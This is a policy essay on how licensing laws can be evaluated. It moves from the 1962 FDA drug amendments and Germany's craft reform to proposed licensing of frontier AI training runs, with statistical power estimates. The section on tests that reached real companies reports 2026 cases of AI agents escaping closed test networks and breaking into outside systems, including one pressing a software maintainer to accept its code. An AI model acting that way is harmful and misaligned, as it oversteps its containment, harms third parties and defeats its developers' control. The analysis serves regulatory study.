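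Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find a single congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that attacked an approval had become too frequent to count. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), sets out the critics' argument that such an agency will lean towards caution because it faces severe consequences for a harmful approval, while other people bear the harm from a delay. The argument is plausible, but it gives only the direction of the error. Estimating the size requires counting products that were never made.

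### How many drugs went missing after 1962

The best-known attempt concerns drug licensing, which some proposals to license AI use as a model. Until October 1962, an American firm had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within a fixed period. Congress then passed amendments that also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people and removed the deadline. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

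From 1951 to 1962, firms introduced an average of 41.5 *new chemical entities* a year, meaning drugs with a compound that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of the fall the law had caused. He assumed that firms aim to have a certain number of drugs on the market and close part of the gap each year:

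*new drugs this year = share of gap closed × (drugs firms want on the market − drugs already there)*

Nobody can observe how many drugs firms want, so Peltzman assumed that the number depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies sell and how much people spend on doctors. He used figures from about two years earlier because a drug then took about that long to develop. He fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that firms closed about two-thirds of the gap between the actual and desired number each year. The equation explained 80 per cent of the variation in the number of new drugs. It also reproduced the drop from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 in 1962, which was an important test because the decline had begun before the law.

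Peltzman then entered the actual prescriptions and spending for the years after 1962. He added each year's predicted drugs to the stock for the next year, as if the law had never passed. The equation predicted 41 new drugs a year:

*missing drugs = 41 predicted − 16 actual = 25 a year*

The shortfall is about 200 drugs over eight years, and Peltzman attributed all of it to the law. As a check, he fitted a simpler equation to differences between 42 types of drug from 1960 to 1962. It predicted that the yearly number of new drugs would rise by 6 per cent after 1962, but it fell by 57 per cent.

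Both equations describe only demand. The first equation's coefficients imply that each extra percentage point of yearly growth in prescriptions eventually produces about seven more new drugs a year, for as long as the growth continues. The equation has no term for how hard the next drug is to find. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries in the 1960s, the resulting shortfall in new drugs would appear in Peltzman's results as an effect of the law.

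### Whether the missing drugs were worth having

A law that keeps 25 useless drugs a year off the market is working as intended. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led the campaign for the amendments, thought that firms were selling expensive new drugs with exaggerated claims. Peltzman reasoned that if this was common, doctors would have tried the new drugs, found them disappointing and stopped prescribing them. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four.

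He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. To value the missing drugs, he estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually paid. His yearly totals, for a market of about $5 billion in 1970, were:

| Effect of the law on consumers | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because fewer new drugs appeared | −300 to −400 |
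| Less waste on ineffective drugs, on pessimistic assumptions | +100 to +150 |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | −50 |

He cut the second figure by more than half to allow for doctors learning from experience, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drugs.

The weak point is the assumption that doctors can tell which drugs work. Most people with a cold recover whatever they take, so a useless cold remedy can keep its sales for years. Seidman similarly argues that a doctor generally won't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. However, Peltzman found 16 drugs from 1960 to 1962 whose value the American Medical Association's experts had questioned, and these lost about 13 per cent of their market share a year. Hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs, bought few new ones at first but nearly as many as other buyers after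 four years.

Those 16 doubtful drugs were 20 per cent of the 80 that the experts assessed from that period. Only 9 of the 94 they assessed from 1964 to 1970 were doubtful, or 10 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, and Peltzman judged the evidence for a real improvement too weak. But if the percentages are right, and the law caused the whole fall in the number of new drugs, it kept out about 7 doubtful drugs and 19 good ones a year. This supports Peltzman's view that the law deprived patients of useful drugs, but not his claim that an arbitrary quota would have had much the same result.

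The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of *important* new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's list was subjective and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant decline. Sales figures also count against the FDA's claim. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), report that new drugs from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 per cent of American drug sales, while those from 1967 to 1971 accounted for only 5.5 per cent. The share should have fallen much less if the law had kept only failures off the market, but sales partly reflect advertising.

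At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to "name one, just one" significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman refused. He was an economist, and his estimate included drugs that had never been invented and so could not be named. He did mention two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. In 1973 an expert could reasonably have put both in the "useful product blocked" cell. In 1975 the maker of practolol withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes and blinded some of them. British doctors went on prescribing oxprenolol for decades.

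Peltzman's totals also leave out safety, which he treated separately. According to Seidman, he found no significant safety benefit so far and thought America would probably be better off accepting more risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress. Eight years is too short to test that view.

### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible reasons for the decline in new drugs. Chemists might have used up the easiest ideas in the 1950s. Better methods of detecting side effects made testing more expensive, and firms might have adopted them without a law. Thalidomide had also frightened firms and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

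Martin Baily, another economist, had tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of a shortage of ideas. He related the number of new drugs per dollar of research to the law and to the number of drugs that firms had introduced in recent years, on the theory that many recent discoveries leave fewer to make. With data from 1954 to 1969, both seemed to affect the number of new drugs. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, the estimated effect of recent discoveries fell by more than 90 per cent and was no longer significant. This shows that the original result was fragile, but it doesn't prove that there were plenty of ideas left, since a count of recent drugs is a crude measure of what remains to be found.

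Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate what would have happened without the amendments, because a shortage of ideas, better safety tests and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, as America already did, but did not require proof that new drugs worked until 1971. To limit the influence of American firms on the British figures, they counted only drugs discovered in each country, and divided that number by research spending from about five years earlier.

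| New drugs per $1 million of research | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and the late 1960s, research spending per new drug rose 5.9-fold in the United States and 2.8-fold in Britain. If American costs would otherwise have risen as much as British costs did, the amendments multiplied them by 5.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 2.1. The study's regression estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3. On this evidence, the amendments caused a large part of the decline in new drugs, but not all of it. Peltzman had claimed they caused all of it.

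The last row of the table also shows that after Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, its output per dollar fell by 58 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in America. One would expect this if such rules are expensive, although American firms were also moving research to Britain at the time.

British firms also sold drugs in America, so the American law probably raised their costs too and narrowed the measured difference between the two countries. That would make the estimate of 2.1 too low. The choice of start date could make it too high. Grabowski and colleagues count 1962 as the first year of the new rules, but Congress passed them only that October. American firms had introduced 42 new drugs a year in 1960 and 1961 and only 27 in 1962, and the law can't have caused much of that drop. The British data also cover only two years before the change, which makes any comparison less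 reliable.

Counts of missing drugs leave out the cost of delay to the drugs that did get through. The FDA took an average of 7 months to approve a new drug before 1962 and 27 months after 1967. For a useful drug,

*loss from delay = benefit per year × extra years of waiting*

so if a heart drug prevents 1,200 deaths a year (an invented figure), 20 extra months cost 2,000 lives. For a harmful drug, the same delay saves lives, and the agency doesn't know in advance which kind it is reviewing. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A month's delay rarely costs as much as it did in that pandemic, so this is a poor guide to the typical drug.

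### Germany's master craftsmen

Drug projects that firms abandoned in 1965 left nothing for researchers to count. But when a government abolishes a licence, some of the people the licence had kept out may enter the field, where researchers can count them.

From 1953, Germans who wanted to start a business in most crafts, from roofing to violin-making, had to be a *Meister*, or master craftsman. This usually meant a three-year apprenticeship, then further training and exams, including in business and teaching. In 2004 the government dropped the requirement for more than half of the trades. Fredriksen and Runst (2018), in *Are estimates of the “natural experiment” in the German crafts sector causal?*, classify 52 trades as freed, 35 as partly freed and 6 as unchanged. In the partly freed trades, the reform let experienced employees get permission to start a business without becoming a *Meister*.

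An earlier difference-in-differences study by Runst and colleagues found that the share of people starting a business in the freed trades rose by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, a large change given that the average over the whole period was only about 2 per cent. The share giving up their business rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. In a separate study, Runst found that migrants' share of the self-employed in these trades rose by about 5 points.

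The trades that kept the requirement are a doubtful comparison group. The original bill kept it for trades that could endanger other people or that trained many apprentices, and these may grow or shrink for different reasons than the other trades. Lobbying also influenced the list. One member of parliament defended the makers of surgical instruments by pointing out that many of them voted for the Social Democrats. The reform also partly freed most of the comparison trades, which would tend to hide some of its effect. Customers can switch between trades, so new firms in a freed trade may take work from a licensed one.

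In May 2004, the same year as the reform, ten countries joined the European Union, eight of them in central and eastern Europe. Their citizens could set up businesses in Germany at once, but most still needed a permit to take a job there. Many of the new migrant tradesmen might not have come without enlargement, but many of those who came also needed the reform to open a business, so the estimate of 5 points probably reflects both changes.

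Fredriksen and Runst sought a better comparison by using synthetic control, with occupations outside the crafts in the pool. These occupations made up more than two-thirds of the mix for business starts. Starts again rose, though erratically, and so did the share of migrants. The rise in closures disappeared, but those estimates vary so much from year to year that they could easily hide a real rise. How trades are classified also matters. Cleaners make up 45 per cent of the people in freed trades in the data, and Fredriksen and Runst left them out because they doubted that the category covered a craft.

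None of these figures measures the quality of the work, such as whether a new bathroom leaks. The studies rely on Germany's microcensus, a yearly survey of 1 per cent of the population, which records people's jobs but not how well they do them. More closures could mean that customers were driving out bad firms, or that the reform had let in many fragile ones.

In February 2020 Germany restored the requirement for twelve of the freed trades, including tilers and parquet layers. Researchers can use this second change, in the opposite direction, with a better comparison group, because the trades that stayed free had been under the same rules as the twelve since 2004. But the government again did not choose the trades at random, and the pandemic arrived within weeks. Some people may also have hurried to register a business before the deadline.

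Any effect on quality would appear slowly, because existing owners could keep operating without the title. If new firms replace 5 per cent of the old ones each year, 23 per cent of firms are new after five years. If the requirement made the new firms' work 10 per cent better, average quality would by then have risen by only about 2 per cent.

### Service quality under licensing

Other occupations provide more direct evidence about quality. Koumenta, Pagliero and Rostam-Afschar (2018), in *Effects of Regulation on Service Quality*, a study for the European Commission, put together six cases:

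| Occupation | Difference in rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, Poland | Easier entry | Numbers more than doubled, with no significant change in overall quality |
| Pharmacists, Italy | Looser limits on pharmacies | Fewer hospital admissions for flu-like illness |
| Tourist guides, Greece | Easier start-up, but higher qualifications | New guides were better educated but got lower ratings |
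| Driving instructors, UK | Stricter training rules | Fewer trainee instructors, lower pass rates, more serious accidents |
| Architects and engineers, Germany | Higher price limits, compulsory insurance | Architects' scores in a peer ranking fell by 18 per cent |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Stricter in Dublin than in London | No significant difference in ratings or hard braking |

The results give little support to the idea that stricter rules reliably improve a service, but they don't show that rules are useless. Several of the measures are only loosely related to what licensing is for. Customer ratings, for example, can reflect a driver's manners but not the strength of a beam in a house. London and Dublin also differ in many ways besides their licensing rules. These cases are less convincing than the evidence on midwife licensing, where researchers could count deaths of the kind the law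 was meant to prevent.

Koumenta and colleagues also point out that licensing can raise the average quality of professionals and still leave the public worse off, if higher prices lead some people to do the work themselves or go without it. A survey of customers would not include those people.

### Estimating missing entry

Peltzman's subtraction works for any licence. The actual number of new products or firms is usually easy to find, but the predicted number depends on an assumption about the trend, as the American drug figures show:

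| Assumption about America without the 1962 law | Predicted drugs a year | Missing drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs follow demand, as in Peltzman's equation | 41 | 25 |
| New drugs change in proportion to Britain's | 35 | 19 |
| Research costs per drug are lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 | 29 to 37 | 13 to 21 |
| New drugs stay at their 1962 level | 27 | 11 |

The second row uses clinical pharmacologist William Wardell's counts of all new drugs, which Peltzman cites as a check on his own result. The third applies the range from Grabowski and colleagues and assumes that firms would have spent the same amount on research. In all four rows, the law appears to have reduced the number of new drugs, but the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest. A careless analyst could get the opposite result by extending a straight line through the figures for 1959 and 1962. That line reaches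 zero in 1964, which would make it appear that the law added 16 new drugs a year.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the missing projects were dangerous, were useful or had simply moved elsewhere.

If a rule deters mainly bad projects, products that predate it should often fail its test. This could be checked in America because the National Academy of Sciences reviewed whether drugs from before 1962 worked. A costly rule can also stop good projects, and these tend to be products with few customers, because an application costs about the same for a rare disease as for a common one. Peltzman found that the average category in which firms introduced important new drugs was nearly twice as large after 1962 as before. This suggests that firms chose projects partly by market size, which is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

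Researchers have to look abroad to detect relocation. Grabowski and Vernon found that after 1962 a growing share of drugs discovered in America went on sale in Britain first, or only there. American law also banned the export of unapproved drugs, so firms built factories in other countries. According to the foreword to Grabowski's book, America's share of the world's new drugs fell from almost a half to little more than a fifth in the decade after the 1962 law. Some of the drugs that American patients got late or not at all were therefore on sale elsewhere, and were not lost to the world as a whole.

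## What could be learned from licensing AI training runs

A drug company needs permission before it sells a medicine, but neither the European Union nor the United States requires permission before a company trains an AI model. Nobody can evaluate such a licence yet, but some public information about the developers, the rules they already follow and their near misses can help us work out what an evaluation could find.

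A *frontier training run* is the training of an AI model at or near the largest scale of computing used so far. The model starts as a structure of random numbers, which the developer's computers adjust as they process enormous amounts of data. Laws usually measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

### The law in December 2026

European rules come closest to a register of training runs. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a computing threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). It reports that the duty can begin while a company is still planning a run, because developers have to reserve computing power well in advance.

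This is registration, because the company can start a run without approval from the Commission's AI Office. The office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a fix and, in serious cases, ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, which rely mainly on publication and reporting. California's, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state.

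The American federal government's position is harder to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary scheme for frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and the public lost access to them. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared the model for a broad launch.

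The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. That description is fair for those models in those weeks, since officials decided when the public could use them, though they did not control training. The administration finished the scheme's standards in August but did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell what a developer must do to meet them. In September the heads of six companies signed a further voluntary accord with President Trump, which includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

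The most detailed bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license auditors rather than models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years could not develop a frontier model without filing a statement with the Commerce Department. Officials could not reject a properly completed statement, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. The statement would list the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its training runs.

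Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need permission to start a training run.

The bill has not passed and may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law would contain. The leading proposals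 it lists are safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, none of which would require a licence to train. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going further with a permanent ban on "superintelligence", under which no licence would be available.

### Permission to train and permission to release

The clearest proposal for approval before training is Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), which describes three licences, using Microsoft and OpenAI as the example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would then need one to train a model there and another to release it. Conditions could include secure facilities, controls on who can access the model, and regular tests for dangerous abilities during training.

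Smith wants to start so early mainly because some harm can happen before release, for instance if a foreign government steals a model from a badly protected data centre. He gained a second reason in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing, including an internal prototype, broke into other companies' systems. A licence that applied only to release would not have covered that prototype.

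The two licences would also leave different evidence behind. If officials refuse to let a company release a model, researchers can test it later to see whether the refusal was justified, but a refused training run leaves no model to test. Officials also have less information when they decide on a training run. They can inspect the company's security and plans, but unlike a drug regulator, they have no product to test.

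### Developers, models and severe incidents

An evaluator would have very few developers to compare, probably closer to ten than to a hundred. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the federal bill set a revenue threshold of $500 million, which would have captured OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. The Center for American Progress also names Microsoft and Nvidia among the American companies developing frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

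There seems to be no reliable public count of models above either computing threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, but that figure is old for such a fast-moving field. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, which will help, but even a complete list of models would not be a list of training runs, because companies abandon some runs and build several products from others. The American bill also counts computing used to change a model later, so a model could cross the threshold months after its main run ended.

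The thresholds may also change. Under the American bill, officials would review the computing threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. If they raised it, fewer runs would be covered even if developers trained the same models.

An evaluator could use the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" to identify severe incidents. It covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does something such as helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The known test incidents of 2026 fell far short of that threshold, so an evaluator would have to treat them as precursors to severe incidents.

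### Tests that reached real companies

Developers test whether their models can hack by giving them practice targets on closed networks. In July 2026 an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got out of such a network and into several outside systems. One belonged to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later.

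Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 attempts by its models at such tests and found six in which a model had reached a real organisation, which it grouped into three incidents. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth incident. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases.

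The third set of figures comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and it counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of those attempts. Seven models took part, but 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. One agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

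These figures come with denominators, which most near-miss reports lack, but the denominators measure different things:

| | Attempts | Attempts that reached outside targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's challenge | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |

The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the ratio doesn't measure how reckless the British tests were, because AISI counted attempts at a single challenge that went wrong, while Anthropic counted a huge collection of tests. A model with no working connection could not have reached anyone, so a better denominator would be the number of attempts in which a model could have reached someone.

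As precursors, these cases are good evidence about one kind of failure, in which a developer fails to contain a capable model during testing. This failure requires a gap in the containment, a model that gets through it, and a target that can suffer serious damage. A licence could require inspectors to check the containment, and fewer escapes would then be a reasonable sign that the requirement worked. The cases provide almost no evidence about serious damage to a target. They also aren't precursors of harm from a stolen model or from one that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because those harms begin in other ways.

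The models in these tests also differed slightly from the ones the public uses. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and Anthropic reports that its models ran without the protections against hacking that it builds into released versions. If a licence improved those protections, escapes in tests run without them might not fall at all.

Reporting is another problem, as it was at French reactors. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, and the British and Anthropic cases came to light within nine days, at least partly because people had started to look. A licensing law passed soon afterwards would begin just after a peak in reports, so reports would probably fall even if the law had no effect. The law might also increase reports by requiring companies to search their records. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable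 under European law but that future ones may not be. A count of official reports could therefore miss some escapes.

AI precursors have one large advantage over a reactor's, because a developer that has kept an old model can give it the same test again, whereas nobody can rerun the week in which a generator failed. Suppose 8 per cent of attempts at a challenge go out of bounds and licensing halves that. About 420 attempts with models from before the law and 420 with models from after it would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a laboratory could run those in far less than a year. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic when one model accounts for nearly all the attempts that go out of bounds. Developers could also train their models to pass a familiar test without making them safer elsewhere.

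### Sixty years before and sixty years after

Suppose developers carry out 30 frontier training runs a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a severe incident. (Both numbers are invented, and the true risk could be far higher or lower.) That would mean an average of 0.6 severe incidents a year. If licensing halved the risk, the average would fall to 0.3.

If officials somehow knew the old rate exactly, they would need about 19.4 expected events, as calculated earlier, to detect a halving with 80 per cent power in a one-sided 5 per cent test. At 0.6 expected events a year, that would take about 32 years.

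They don't know the old rate, so they need to estimate it from the years before the law. Take two periods of equal length. If the law did nothing, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If it halved the risk, two-thirds of the incidents should fall in the first. The number of incidents needed to tell a share of one-half from a share of two-thirds is roughly

*((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 54*

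The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 0.5 and 0.471 measure how much chance affects whether a single incident falls before or after the law. With 0.6 incidents a year before the law and 0.3 after, it takes about 60 years on each side of the law to reach a total of 54 incidents.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Runs a year | Risk per run before licensing | Cut in risk | Years after the law, old rate known | Years before *and* years after, old rate unknown |
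|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | half | 32 | 60 |
| 100 | 2% | half | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 2% | half | 97 | 180 |
| 30 | 10% | half | 6 | 12 |
| 30 | 0.1% | half | 650 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 2% | nine-tenths | 8 | 15 |
| 30 | 2% | a fifth | 240 | 460 |

A review after five years would provide some evidence. If licensing had no effect, the expected number of severe incidents would be 3, and the chance of seeing none would be 5 per cent. If licensing halved the risk, the chance of seeing none would be 22 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between the two would, after five years without a severe incident, put the probability that licensing worked at 82 per cent. But this requires knowing that the risk before licensing was 2 per cent and not 0.2 per cent. If it was 0.2 per cent, the chance of five years without a severe incident would be 74 per cent if licensing had no effect and 86 per cent if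 it halved the risk, so the same record would hardly change anyone's mind.

Two incidents in five years would be about equally likely either way (22 and 25 per cent), so reviewers who found two would learn almost nothing from the count about whether the law worked.

### The other methods

Even sixty years of data would help only if the risk of a severe incident per run would stay the same without licensing, and it won't. AP notes that two years ago people mostly knew AI for looking things up and making pictures, while today's frontier models solve long problems and write their developers' internal code. Suppose the risk would rise from 2 to 4 per cent per run without licensing, and licensing halves it. The risk then stays at 2 per cent, and a before-and-after study finds no effect. If the number of runs also doubles, so does the number of severe incidents, even though licensing prevents half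 of those that would otherwise have happened.

An interrupted time series is meant to estimate what would have happened without a licence by projecting the earlier trend. Severe incidents have no earlier trend to project, and the figures for escapes during tests cover only a few months and come from several laboratories that counted them differently. It would also be unclear when the earlier period ended. A federal licence that began in 2028, say, would follow European enforcement, state laws, the June executive order and the September accord, all of which may already have changed what developers do.

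Comparing places is no easier. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If Europe required a licence and OpenAI made its models safer to get one, Americans would probably get the safer models too. Suppose that prevented ten incidents in Europe and ten in America. Difference-in-differences would then estimate an effect of zero, even though the licence had prevented twenty incidents. Harm also crosses borders. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can break into a server in France, so it isn't obvious which country's total should include the incident.

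A researcher could compare developers instead of countries, but there are too few developers. If one of six similar companies needed a licence before the others did, the placebo test used with synthetic control could never give a p-value below 1/6, however safe that company became. Adding Chinese developers would enlarge the group, but they work under different rules, and American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

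Chinese companies have also shown that computing can easily move abroad. They rented restricted chips in data centres outside China until, as Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to address the practice. An American developer that was refused a licence might do something similar in a country without licensing. Risky runs would then fall in the United States but might not fall worldwide. In the boating example, the drownings that moved to the neighbouring country stayed there, but a model trained abroad can cause harm anywhere, including in the United States.

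Developers could also avoid the requirement by staying below the threshold, either by stopping a run just short of 10²⁶ operations or by finding a method that needs less computing for the same ability. The gap between the two laws could help an evaluator, because models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations should appear in the European notifications even though the American bill leaves them out. A cluster of models at 9 × 10²⁵ would be a fairly clear sign of avoidance, provided the Commission shared the figures. Avoidance through more efficient methods would be much harder to identify, since developers look for such methods anyway to save money.

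Companies also use powerful models internally for months without releasing them, and outsiders may not know that these models exist. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that the bill's sponsors think the government has no reliable way to track how quickly AI systems are taking over AI research inside labs. An evaluator who counted only released models would miscount both training runs and incidents.

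Risk models like those for reactors need a failure rate for every part. A new AI model has no track record from which to estimate one, and Smith thought in 2024 that the science of testing such models was still at an early stage. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. An analyst could still build an event tree for an escaped agent, and it might show which safeguard matters most, but its estimate of the total risk would mostly reflect guesses.

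Bounds represent this uncertainty better, but they are wide. If 150 licensed runs over five years produce no severe incident, the rule of three implies that the risk under licensing could still be as high as 3/150, or 2 per cent a run, the same as the risk assumed before the law. Suppose everyone also agrees that the risk without a licence would have been between 1 and 4 per cent a run. At 30 runs a year, that gives 0 to 0.6 incidents a year with the law and 0.3 to 1.2 without it, so the effect is anywhere from 1.2 fewer incidents a year to 0.3 more. Five years without a severe incident, even combined with this fairly generous assumption, doesn't establish that the law did any good.

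Training runs prevented by a licence would be about as hard to count as missing drugs. Suppose there are 30 runs in the year a licence begins and 75 five years later. If the number would have grown by 20 per cent a year without the licence, the licence prevented none. If it would have grown by 40 per cent a year, there would have been 161 runs in the fifth year, so the licence prevented 86 in that year alone. Both growth rates are plausible for this industry.

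### Questions an evaluator could answer

Compliance is the easiest thing to measure. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Anyone can check in a year how many have since published them. The initial figure of more than 30 is a reasonable starting point, but it omits companies that broke the rule and took part in the office's informal talks.

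Evaluators could also measure delay, because AI companies sometimes disclose when they would have released a model without the restriction. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on 26 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open access that day. Axios reported the government's approval on 8 July, so the delay was about 12 days. The public lost access to the Anthropic models for a little under three weeks. Licensing training runs would produce similar dates for the application, the decision and the start of the run. But a company that expects a long wait may apply early, in which case the authority's processing time would overstate the developer's delay.

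Records could also help show whether the delay did any good. If officials or outside testers found a serious fault during those 12 days and OpenAI fixed it, there should be a record. If they found nothing, either the delay turned out to be unnecessary or the testing wasn't good enough, and the record might not show which.

Changes in safety practice are probably the most useful to study. Inspectors could take a random sample of the environments in which companies test their models and check whether each has a live connection to the internet. If 60 of 200 were connected before a licence required checks and 10 of 200 were connected a year later (invented figures), the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. There are so few developers that inspectors could visit all of them rather than a sample. They could make the same before-and-after comparison for controls on who can copy a model,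 or for how soon a company notices an escape.

It would still be difficult to say what caused the improvement. Every company with an escaped agent had a strong reason to check its networks in August 2026, whether or not it needed a licence. The September accord also committed the largest developers to audits before any law did, so a statute that required audits might get credit for audits they were already doing. Dated internal plans would help to separate the law's effect from what companies were already doing. So would the independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff, so the investigation would show in detail how one company operated before any licence existed.

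An evaluator could also test part of the officials' judgement. When a licence to train includes a forecast of what the model will be able to do, the evaluator can compare the forecast with the finished model. If the officials were often badly wrong about the runs they approved, they were probably wrong about some they refused. Poor forecasts would be a good reason to doubt that the officials had stopped the right runs, though the comparison wouldn't reveal how many dangerous models they had prevented.

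### Whether an evaluation would be worth having

The strongest reason to expect an evaluation to fail is the number of incidents it would need. To show in the ordinary way that a licence had halved a 2 per cent risk, researchers would need about 54 severe incidents, 36 of them before the law. No legislature would wait for 36 disasters of that size before acting, or leave the law alone while 18 more happened. By then the rules, the companies and the technology would have changed many times. If the incident people fear most is a permanent loss of control over an AI system, it might happen only once. Meanwhile the evaluator would publish figures on compliance and safety practice, and ministers could easily present these as proof that the licence had prevented a catastrophe. Canada's firearms agency similarly counted the licences it issued but never connected them to deaths.

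That argument is right about catastrophes, and no method here gets around it, but an evaluation can be useful without a reliable estimate of the disasters prevented. A licence can work only if companies obey it, inspectors notice when they don't, and the conditions change how models behave. An evaluator could see any of these fail within a year or two of the law's start. If half the test networks still had a live connection after two years of licensing, or a licensed developer's new models escaped from an old test as often as its earlier ones had, legislators would have good grounds to change the law without waiting for a severe incident.

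Evaluators would also learn fastest if the risk were high, which is when people most need them to. If each run carried a 10 per cent risk of a severe incident instead of 2 per cent, 30 runs a year would produce three such incidents a year on average, and there would be only a 5 per cent chance of a year without any by luck. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, nobody would learn much from the incident count in a lifetime, and the case for the licence would have to rest on how bad a single incident could be.

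## Writing a licensing law so that it can be evaluated

Much of the evidence that could help evaluate AI licensing will exist only if the law requires someone to collect it. In their note for the Federal Reserve, Kay and Migueis urge regulators to plan for this while drafting a rule, and to involve the staff who will later evaluate it. Some options are cheap, but others require treating similar companies differently, which is harder to defend.

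### Before the rule begins

The best time to measure how companies behave without licensing is before the requirement takes effect. Inspectors could record how many test networks have a live internet connection, and the law could require developers to keep their old models for retesting. This would take staff time and perhaps delay the start of licensing by a few months. The baseline would not show how companies behave without licensing if they had already changed their behaviour in anticipation, and Kay and Migueis warn that firms often react to speeches and draft proposals long before a rule takes effect.

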